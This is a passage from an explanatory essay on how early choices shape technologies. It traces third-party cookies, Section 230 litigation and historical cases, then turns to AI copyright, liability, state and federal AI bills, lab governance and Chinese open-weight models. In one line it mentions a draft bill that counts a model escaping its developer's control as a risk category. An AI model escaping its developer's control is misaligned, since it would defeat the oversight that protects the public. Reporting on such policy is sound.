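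American plaintiffs have found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies design their products rather than users' posts. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman's compulsive use of their services, and awarded $6 million. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Both companies said they would appeal. The sums are small for them, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and higher courts could still decide that Section 230 covers some of these designs.

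Age limits have changed faster. A 1998 American privacy law required websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most social networks responded by setting 13 as their minimum age, but they rarely checked users' ages. In Australia, a minimum age of 16 took effect on 10 December 2025, and platforms are responsible for enforcing it. By mid-January they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children stayed away, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones. American courts have blocked several state age limits for social media on free-speech grounds, though in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic sites.

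## Web cookies and the growth of tracking for advertising

While courts and Congress worked out who was responsible for posts, a browser company was deciding how websites would recognise their visitors. In June 1994 Lou Montulli, a 24-year-old programmer at the newly founded Netscape, wrote a five-page description of what became the cookie. The description did not contain the word "privacy", according to a New York Times feature on the cookie's history reprinted in Taipei Times (2001).

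### A memory for the web

A browser requests a page from a website's computer, called the server, then receives it and disconnects. The server handles the next request as if it came from a new visitor. This kept early web software simple but made online shops awkward to build, because the server kept no record of what was in a customer's basket from one page to the next.

*HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) describes some workarounds that programmers had. They could write the basket's contents into the page's address, but then pressing the Back button removed items. They could recognise a computer by its internet address, but many people shared an address or got a new one each time they went online.

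A cookie is a short piece of text that a server sends with a page. The browser stores it and returns it with later requests to the same server. It often holds only a number, which the server uses to look up the customer's record. Montulli considered giving each browser a single number that every site could see, but rejected the idea because it would have let anyone follow people around the web. That autumn, Netscape released a test version of its browser that supported cookies. History of Information's *Louis Montulli II Invents the HTTP Cookie* reports that Netscape first used them to check whether visitors to its own site had been there before.

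### How one cookie connects three sites

Montulli's precaution had a gap, which he later called "a problem that I missed" in an interview with Kihn (2019). A web page can include images from other servers. The browser fetches them automatically, and those servers can send cookies too.

Suppose Anna visits a newspaper's website, a health site and an online shoe shop, all of which rent advertising space to a firm called AdCo.

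1. Anna opens a newspaper article about mortgages. The page includes an image from AdCo's server, so her browser contacts AdCo and passes on the article's address. AdCo sends back an advertisement and a cookie containing the number 5127.
2. That evening she reads about diabetes on the health site. Her browser fetches another advertisement from AdCo and returns the number 5127 along with the page's address. AdCo now knows that the same browser opened both pages.
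3. A week later she looks at boots in the shop, and AdCo adds them to the record. When she orders a pair, she gives the shop her name. If the shop shares it with AdCo, the whole record has a name attached.

The newspaper and the health site can't read AdCo's cookie, and neither learns that Anna visited the other. Only AdCo sees all three visits, though Anna never chose to deal with AdCo. Engineers call AdCo's cookie a third-party cookie because it comes from neither the user nor the site she is visiting. AdCo can use its record of her visits to show her advertisements for boots on the newspaper's pages, limit how often she sees the same advertisement, and charge advertisers more.

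### A privacy rule that browsers ignored

In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes the internet's technical standards, set up a small team to write a formal standard for cookies. David Kristol of Bell Labs led it, and Montulli was a member. Kristol had proposed a simpler design with more privacy protection, which at first had considerable support. But the team soon decided to build on Netscape's cookies because, little more than a year after their release, so many people already had them.

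That same month Koen Holtman, a Dutch computer scientist, warned that companies could use cookies to follow people from site to site. "Someone is bound to try this trick," Holtman wrote. In February 1996 the team added a rule against such tracking. The team's members were barely aware of advertising networks, the firms that place advertisements on many sites. DoubleClick, which soon became one of the largest, had incorporated only the month before.

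The IETF published the standard, RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), in February 1997. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies in most cases. Browsers could offer a setting to accept them, but it had to be off by default.

Advertising firms objected strongly. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick wrote that the rule was practically a ban, since 99 percent of people would see no reason to change the setting. A Microsoft engineer argued that it could hurt small sites that depended on advertising. Supporters of the rule replied that the networks could still show advertisements but could not choose them by tracking people. One participant suggested a compromise in which browsers would accept third-party cookies from firms that declared how they used the data and let auditors verify this, but the major browsers never adopted it.

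Netscape and Microsoft added cookie controls but left third-party cookies on by default. A revised standard in October 2000 kept the privacy rule, and both companies ignored it again.

Montulli, who co-wrote the rule, had decided in 1996 that Netscape's browser would accept third-party cookies. According to AdExchanger's *The Magic Cookie, Longtime Enabler Of Ad Tech, Dies At 30*, he allowed them because users could see which companies had left cookies on their computers and could turn cookies off. He also feared that a ban would push advertisers towards fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of settings and leaves nothing for the user to delete.

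### Why the warning wasn't enough

The Collingridge dilemma explains little of this failure. The engineers foresaw the harm before the industry had grown, and the remedy was a single default setting. But they lacked proof, and when people asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. A clear example came in 1999, when DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held the buying habits of 88 million catalogue shoppers, and planned to combine some of that data with its own. DoubleClick dropped the plan after a public outcry and a federal inquiry, but it continued to use cookies.

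Kristol's main explanation is commercial. Netscape and Microsoft gave browsers away to win users and sold server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted advertising, and the users who stood to gain privacy weren't paying customers. The IETF could not force anyone to follow its standards, and users put little pressure on the companies. One study found that users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies, though many probably didn't know cookies existed.

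Kristol also blames delay. The team took seven months to write the standard, and the IETF took another seven to publish it. By then Microsoft had become a serious competitor to Netscape, and advertising networks were common. A faster process would have met less opposition, but it might not have changed the result. Either company could have switched the default in any new release without waiting for a standard.

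A government could have required the change. Kristol's team thought third-party cookies might already be illegal under a 1995 European directive that called for informed consent before companies collected personal data. European data protection officials criticised browsers' handling of cookies in 1999, but the default stayed the same.

### Advertising as the web's business model

Websites sold advertising before they could track readers across the web. The online magazine HotWired ran some of the first banner advertisements in October 1994. Sites could choose advertisements to suit the page, as printed magazines do. Charging readers was harder because the web had no built-in way to pay. Its designers reserved a code for "Payment Required" but never settled how it should work.

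According to AdExchanger, the number of web users rose from 20 million to 260 million between 1996 and 2000, and digital advertising revenue grew thirtyfold. Third-party cookies let a small site sell advertising based on what its readers had done on other sites. A gardening site could sell space to a car maker if some of its readers had been looking at cars. This gave thousands of publishers, as well as the advertising firms, a reason to defend the default.

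### Changing the default later

The European Union tried to change tracking by law. A 2002 directive required websites to tell users about cookies and let them refuse, and a 2009 amendment required consent. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, set stricter conditions for valid consent. Websites responded with cookie banners. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that many sites broke the rules or designed banners to push people into agreeing. The law had left websites to ask for consent, although they earned more when users agreed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state their choice once, through their browser.

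Some browser makers changed the default themselves. Apple's Safari restricted third-party cookies from its release in 2003. Mozilla planned a similar default for Firefox in 2013. ReTargeter's *Firefox and the Third-Party Cookie* reports that a lawyer for the advertising industry called the plan a "nuclear first strike". Mozilla then held the change back. Eich (2013) explained in *C is for Cookie* that the test version interfered with some sites people wanted to use and still let some trackers through. Firefox began to block known trackers by default in 2019. Apple blocked all third-party cookies in Safari in 2020, and from that September its block covered every browser on the iPhone.

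In April 2021, Apple also began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Kircher and colleagues cite an estimate that app developers lost 20 percent of their revenue per advertisement as a result. Other research found no clear decline in new app development.

Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, still allowed third-party cookies. In January 2020 Google announced that it would remove them within two years and replace them with a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox, which kept more of the data inside the browser. One tool shared a person's general interests with advertisers, but not which pages the person had read.

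But Google also sells advertising. Without third-party cookies, it would still know what people did on its own search engine and YouTube, while many competitors would lose their main source of data. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority therefore supervised the plan, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the authority ordered a pause in 2024. That July, four and a half years after announcing the plan, Google gave up on removing the cookies (Meyer, 2024, *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*).

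Google then promised to ask Chrome users to choose, but dropped the plan in April 2025. The Current points out that this came days after an American judge ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in two advertising technology markets. In October 2025 Google also ended Privacy Sandbox. Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies* says that Google would remove the main tools in Chrome 150, scheduled for July 2026.

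In 2026, AdCo can still follow Anna with a cookie if she uses Chrome with its default settings. Safari blocks the cookie. Since 2022, Firefox has kept a separate set of cookies for each site she visits, so AdCo would see her as three unconnected readers.

### What third-party cookies are worth

Readers lose little by blocking third-party cookies. *Browsing without Third-Party Cookies* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,000 popular sites with and without these cookies and found no substantial difference in layout, text or images, though the comparison would not reveal every fault, such as a broken login. Publishers bear the main cost, and estimates of its size vary.

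| Evidence | Effect on publishers' advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| Google's experiment, 2019 | 52% lower without third-party cookies |
| Chrome experiment, 2025 working paper | 29.1% lower |
| Chrome experiment, later published version | about 35% lower; about 66% lower in the EU |
| Apple's block of September 2020 | 1.2% lower per iPhone advertisement at the average site |

The 2019 figure comes from *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023), which reviews earlier research. In the Chrome experiment, Google randomly assigned users to keep cookies, lose them, or have Privacy Sandbox instead. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi studied more than 200 million advertisements from this experiment in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (2025) and estimated that a publisher earning $100 with cookies would earn about $71 without them and $72 with Privacy Sandbox. Boston University's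 *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* gives the later figures and discloses that the Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research. The British competition authority, quoted by PPC Land, estimated a loss of around 30 percent per advertisement even with Privacy Sandbox.

These experiments probably overstate what publishers would lose if every browser blocked the cookies. As long as some people remain trackable, advertisers can move their money to them, which makes people they can't track look less valuable. Kircher and colleagues found signs of this after Apple's block. Advertisement prices on iPhones fell below those on Android phones, while prices rose on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track many of the same people. By the summer of 2021 both differences had largely disappeared.

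Kircher and colleagues think ad prices on iPhones recovered because advertising firms found other ways to track people, but their data do not show those methods directly. Another possible cause is Apple's new rule for apps, which may have led some advertisers to move from iPhone apps back to websites. Big sites lost more than the 1.2 percent average.

A complete ban could still hurt publishers by sending advertisers elsewhere. One estimate in the 2023 review is that ending all online tracking without a replacement would move $32 billion to $39 billion from the open web to companies such as Google, Meta and Apple.

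### Would advertisers have tracked people anyway?

Perhaps the 1997 default mattered less than it seems, because advertisers would have found another method. Benjamin Franz made this argument while the standard was still a draft, warning that sites had many hidden ways to share information about users and that banning the visible one would give people a false sense of security. The idea of tracking people for advertising was also easy to think of. Holtman foresaw it as a danger, and Robinson (2021) claims in *On Being (Probably) The First Independent Inventor Of The Tracking Cookie* to have thought of it independently as a business.

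Later events support Franz. In the early 2000s a developer on a Mozilla discussion thread described how advertising firms got around the setting that blocked third-party cookies. A site sent the browser to DoubleClick and straight back, so DoubleClick briefly counted as the site the user was visiting. In 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty in the United States over its tracking of Safari users after telling them that the browser's default setting would protect them. Microsoft's *Privacy Beyond Blocking Cookies* explains that any third-party content can help build a profile of a user, even one who blocks all cookies.

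But the substitutes were not as good, especially in the 1990s, when internet addresses identified people unreliably and browsers exposed fewer details for fingerprinting. Even in the Chrome experiment, after years of work on alternatives, advertisers paid much less to reach people without cookies. Firms would also have had to justify bypassing a setting that users expected to protect them, which is harder than defending a default.

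If browsers had followed the 1997 rule, advertising would almost certainly have survived. Google built its search business on advertisements that match what a person has just typed, which requires no record of the other sites that person has visited. Advertisers would probably have relied for longer on search terms and the subject of a page. Companies whose users log in, such as Facebook, might have gained an even larger advantage, because they can recognise people without a third-party cookie.

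## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives short answers, for each of the eight cases, to the four questions set out at the beginning.

| Case | Live alternative | Decisive choice | How long the result lasted, and why | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental printing | Yes: Spain required permits from 1502 | Nobody chose open entry; Venice enforced censorship from 1559, 90 years after its first press | Open entry for about a century; Venetian censorship for decades, while the republic wanted the pope's goodwill | Burned stock and lost sales, which publishers bore |
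| Ottoman printing | Yes: presses in other scripts from 1493 | Unknown; a sultan licensed the first Turkish press in 1727 | Turkish printing stayed rare until the 1830s, for disputed reasons | Modest once the state wanted printed matter |
| English printing | Yes: the free Dutch trade | 1695 and 1710, over 200 years after the first press | Over 300 years, because later Parliaments kept both decisions | One refusal by the Commons to renew a law |
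| Telegraph | Yes: each country began with the system the other ended up with | Britain 1868; United States 1844–66 | Past the 1930s, under a public owner in Britain and a powerful private one in the United States | Britain bought about 30 companies, then ran a deficit |
| Radio | Yes: Canada's mixed system; reserved channels in the United States | 1922–34, soon after regular broadcasting began | About 90 years, because existing stations kept their channels | Low for additions on new frequencies; unknown for full reversal |
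| Internet protocols | Yes: the OSI standards; longer addresses | 1974 to the early 1990s | About 50 years, because networks have to change together | Addresses: over 30 years so far; web encryption: about five |
| Internet rules of the 1990s | Yes: reserved public capacity; liability after a warning | 1990–97, as the public came online | About 30 years, because Congress changed little | New laws and lawsuits, still in progress |
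| Web cookies | Yes: the 1997 standard blocked third-party cookies | 1994–97 | About 30 years in the most used browsers, because websites and advertisers earn money from them | One changed setting, plus lost advertising revenue |

### What made an arrangement hard to undo

The internet's 32-bit address has been the hardest thing in the table to change, and it is the only case of lock-in. England's freedom from press licensing is much older, but Parliament could have ended it.

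In 1983, ARPA could still have changed the length of internet addresses by itself, but moving to longer addresses now depends on thousands of network operators. A browser maker, by contrast, can block third-party cookies on its own. The claim that early choices have lasting effects is therefore well supported for standards that many parties have to change together.

States changed laws and ownership even after a technology had spread, when they were willing to accept the expense or other losses. Britain bought its telegraph companies after the network had reached most of the country, and Russia installed internet filters when half its people were already online. Venice let its leading publishers lose business in return for better relations with the pope. The United States did not follow Britain in buying the telegraph, probably because Western Union was strong enough to prevent it.

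### Openings that came later

Some of the decisive moments in the history of printing came long after its invention, during upheavals that had little to do with the technology. Luther's quarrel with the Church made the number of printers in a German city matter, and a military defeat of Venice's friends made its government willing to censor. This history is better described as a series of chances to steer the technology than as a single early one. Such chances don't always depend on a crisis, though, since Britain nationalised its telegraph without one.

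These openings are hard to plan for because nobody can choose when a crisis will happen, but people who lose during one can prepare for the next. Capoccia (2016), in *Critical Junctures*, includes near misses among the episodes that can shape institutions for a long time. The defeat of American educational broadcasters in 1934 fits this description, since they went on to help prepare the public system of 1967.

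Nuclear weapons, which are not among the eight cases, were a new technology that arrived during a crisis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on the years 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The crisis let people propose an idea that would have seemed naive at most other times, but it didn't make rivals agree. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, which, according to one study in the review, it saw as an attempt to cement American dominance.

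### Foresight and power

Most people who made lasting choices did not realize how much they were deciding. In 1927, Congress hardly discussed what kind of broadcasting it wanted, and the internet's designers left security off their list of aims.

The popes and the engineers who wrote the cookie standard saw the danger early, but neither group could make others obey. So early actors who can tell which choices matter also need the power to enforce their decisions, or allies who have it.

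*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) argues that political scientists lost sight of power when they borrowed models like the urn from economics. It quotes Brian Arthur's example of an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers settle on one side of the road through many small accidents, such as a dog running into the street. In France, by contrast, officials chose the side. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard to Belgium, Switzerland, Poland and other countries.

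Most of the eight cases are more like Paris than the island, in that a parliament, a small commission or a browser company made the choice. The main exception is open entry to printing on the continent, which nobody decided on.

### How to judge whether a moment was critical

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period has to be short compared with the process it starts. The term also has to be applied to a specific institution, because a period can be critical for one and not for another. The year 1695 was critical for English newspapers but much less so for the theatre, which Parliament put under licensing in 1737.

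They suggest two measures of how critical a juncture was. The "probability jump" is how much more likely the outcome became, and "temporal leverage" is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. They combine the two in a formula:

score = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose one decision raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 and a later one raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula gives 0.33 for the earlier decision and 0.05 for the later one, so the earlier one scores about seven times as high even before time is considered.

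Capoccia and Kelemen don't want historians to calculate such scores, since nobody knows the probabilities. They offer the formula as a way to see what historians are really arguing about. The time ratio alone is still useful for a rough comparison, if one counts how long each result has lasted so far:

- Parliament took about five months to let licensing lapse, and the result has lasted some 800 times as long.
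- American radio took its commercial form in about a year and a half, and has kept it for some 65 times as long.
- The contest over internet protocols took nearly twenty years, and the result has lasted only about twice as long so far.

The formula uses a logarithm because the effects of older events have had more time to last, but it does not include the age of the technology. The highest of the three ratios is for a decision Parliament made when English printing was more than two centuries old.

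Capoccia and Kelemen also ask for evidence that things could have gone another way. One strict rule they discuss counts only options that were available, were considered by the people in charge, and lost narrowly. Longer internet addresses come close to meeting this rule. Reserved radio channels meet it less well, because the Senate vote was not especially close. The Ottoman case meets it least well, because records are lacking.

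Another useful question is whether the same choice would have come up again. Capoccia and Kelemen compare two moments in the history of European Union law. In the 1950s a junior German customs official suggested a clause that lets national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice. Governments accepted it without foreseeing its effects, and it gave the court a steady supply of cases it could use to extend its power. In 1963 and 1964 the court issued two famous rulings on the force of European law. Capoccia and Kelemen consider the clause, but not the rulings, a critical juncture, because the court could have made the rulings in some later case.

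By this reasoning, the 1997 cookie default was less critical than it looks, since browser makers could reconsider it with every release. The length of an internet address was more critical because the designers could not easily change it once the network had grown.

David Collier and Gerardo Munck's volume *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* uses a narrower definition than Capoccia and Kelemen's, counting a juncture as critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy of change. This keeps historians from tracing every outcome back to an earlier and earlier cause. But it excludes episodes such as 1641, when English press licensing collapsed, only to return two years later. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition would include that episode, because it allows a juncture to be critical even if nothing changes in the end. Their definition is better for testing the claim that early choices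 have lasting effects, because the narrower one leaves out the cases where change didn't last.

### Why famous cases mislead

Selection bias is a systematic error caused by how cases enter a study. Historians remember the QWERTY keyboard because it lasted, while early choices that people quietly reversed rarely become examples. The eight cases include several early arrangements that did not last. Britain's first telegraph system was private, and its first broadcaster belonged to radio manufacturers. The ARPANET had 8-bit addresses, and the American government's internet backbone barred most business.

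*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) shows that choosing cases by their outcome can make the main cause look less important than it is. In the paper's invented data, each extra point on the cause goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. Among only the cases with high outcomes, the figure falls to 0.18, because a case with a weak cause gets into that group only if something else pushed its outcome up.

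This is also a problem for sceptics of the early-choice claim. A late decision may become famous only if something unusual, such as a political crisis, helped it last, so the late openings in the table could partly result from which decisions became famous.

Studying only the decisions that lasted can't show whether early ones are more likely to last. Suppose officials make 20 decisions about a technology in its first decade and 200 over the next century, and that 8 of the early ones and 20 of the late ones last. An early decision is then four times as likely to last (40 percent against 10 percent), yet most lasting decisions are late. Someone who knew only about the 8 early decisions that lasted would think that early choices always last, and someone who studied all 28 lasting decisions might think that timing hardly matters. Both would also need to know about the 192 decisions that didn't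 last.

The eight cases are therefore enough to prove that late change is possible, but not to estimate how often it succeeds. To estimate that, historians would have to list all the decisions about a technology, including the dull ones, before checking which had lasted.

Famous examples also spread for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Bolinska and Martin give a case from the history of science in *The Tragedy of the Canon*. Philosophers often said that an unexpected bright spot in the shadow of a disc won scientists over to the wave theory of light. The philosopher John Worrall checked the sources and found that the committee judging the theory for a prize was more impressed by how it explained effects that were already known. The story of the Ottoman printing ban spread in much the same way.

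### Tim Wu's cycle from open to closed

The law professor Tim Wu proposed a rival pattern in his 2010 book *The Master Switch*. In the WNYC Studios interview *Tim Wu's The Master Switch*, he describes how an invention gives rise to an open industry with many small businesses. Then "some great strongman" combines them into a monopoly that lasts until a new invention or the government breaks it up. If this happens regardless of the first rules, early choices matter much less than people who emphasize them think.

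The American telegraph and radio fit this pattern well. Today's online platforms are the best evidence for Wu's argument, because the same few companies came to dominate under both American and European liability rules.

Other cases go the opposite way. British broadcasting began with a single company, and a commercial television competitor arrived in 1955. The Stationers' Company lost control of English printing in 1695, and no company has controlled it since. The internet's protocols are still free for anyone to use, although large companies run many of the services that depend on them.

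Even Wu's American examples are less uniform than his account suggests. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo find in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (2011) that "open" means something different in each turn of the telephone's history. The market looked open in 1907, when independent companies had 3.1 million telephones and Bell had 3.0 million, but many of the independents opposed rules requiring them to connect with other networks and hoped to become monopolists themselves. Western Union's fall doesn't fit his account either, because one closed system replaced another without an open period in between.

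The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing Wu's book in The American Prospect (2011), complains that Wu never explains what drives the cycle. Wu blames the slow spread of FM radio on David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcasting company RCA. Starr answers that FM also spread slowly in countries where Sarnoff had no influence. Australia started FM broadcasts in 1947, stopped them in 1961 for lack of listeners and tried again in 1975. Listeners already had AM radios, which explains FM's slow spread better than Sarnoff's schemes do.

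In a review also titled *The Master Switch*, Mueller (2011) makes a similar complaint about causes but grants that open media industries routinely consolidate. One of several explanations from economists is that firms stay flexible until a winning design emerges, then invest in specialised production, which favours tighter control of the whole process. But Decherney and colleagues cite a study in which car makers took over more stages of production as their industry matured, while six other industries showed no consistent pattern.

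Wu doesn't think monopoly is inevitable or permanent. He wants to keep companies that carry information separate from those that create it. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’* (2025), he describes a recurring public reaction against concentrated power, such as the New Deal. This pattern is close to the idea of repeated openings.

Starr's most useful objection is that a monopoly need not restrict what people can say. The early American Post Office was a monopoly, but it carried newspapers cheaply whatever their views. Bell had a near-monopoly from about 1920, but as a common carrier it had to treat all customers' messages alike. Governments can add such rules late, as Congress did for the telegraph in 1910.

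## The early choices now being made about AI

Courts, legislatures and companies are now deciding many of the same questions about AI that their predecessors decided about print, radio and the internet. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology popular, is only four years old, so nobody can say how long the results will last. But for each decision, we can already ask who made it, whether there was a realistic alternative and how hard the decision would be to reverse.

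### Copyright in training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider several factors, including whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. Congress has not said how fair use applies to AI, so judges are deciding case by case.

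In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether AI companies could train models on books without permission. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works, and he described the evidence future plaintiffs should bring.

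ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes in its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this infringed copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

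The decision is narrower than that description suggests. The judges distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI and, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, saw the dispute as a matter of familiar copyright questions. Their ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

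Authors and news publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and their suits were still pending in November 2026. The *New York Times* filed the best-known suit in December 2023.

In the European Union, by contrast, copyright law has since 2019 let companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, though lawyers dispute how far this covers generative AI. American law could still move in that direction or another, because other appeals courts may disagree with the Third Circuit, and the Supreme Court or Congress could override them all. Undoing the training itself would be harder. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept its models, which suggests that authors who win are more likely to get money than to see a model withdrawn.

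### Liability for what a model produces

Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot generates its own answers. The law's two sponsors have said they did not mean to protect such output. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the law covers it.

The first lawsuits resolved little. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer that accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it. That month a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, which could make its maker liable for a defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

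EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that counts software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, people harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

California passed a law in September 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December. Companies and many Republicans in Washington prefer a single national rule, but Congress has struggled to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though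 an executive order cannot repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. As with England's Licensing Act, the time limit would make the decision easier to reverse, because the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

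Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

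Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, and the laboratories they checked could pay them.

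The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of California's law. Four months earlier, Sunil (2026) had reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had asked Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Critics thought the draft fell short of that standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

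In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) fears that a weak federal law could use up the current interest in AI regulation and prevent a stronger one. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft bill left out some of what the company wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The draft is not law, and the state laws remain in force for now.

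The EU passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. It also proposed moving the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal kept the law's bans on practices such as social scoring, which had applied since February 2025. Duties that have not yet started are easy to postpone because few companies have finished paying to comply with them.

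### Who controls the laboratories

Anthropic chose an unusual structure before selling any shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, describes two bodies with special voting rights:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- A holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders will own a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters.

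Outside investors could therefore buy every ordinary share and still lose a vote to the founders. The founders' share carries no right to profits, so they can also give away their wealth without giving up control.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders lose this power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust can therefore check the founders only while enough employees support it. If enough founders leave, the trust will largely run the company.

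OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

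The attorneys general had this influence because they supervise charities. OpenAI's choice to form as a charity in 2015, when it had no product to sell, gave public officials a say in its ownership ten years later. They have much less influence over Anthropic, which was never a charity. Anthropic's structure looks hard for outsiders to undo, though its founders and employees could change much of it.

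### Chinese models in American products

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. Several Chinese companies publish theirs, so any business can download a model, adapt it and run it on its own computers. Price is a large part of the appeal. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

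On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report by their Republican chairmen on the use of Chinese AI models in the US. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report's warning that once these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

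The report's foreword compares AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers, which took years and billions of dollars to replace. A congressional committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairmen write that replacing an AI model "can take months of work", but they argue that AI is harder to deal with in another way, because companies can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows which products contain it.

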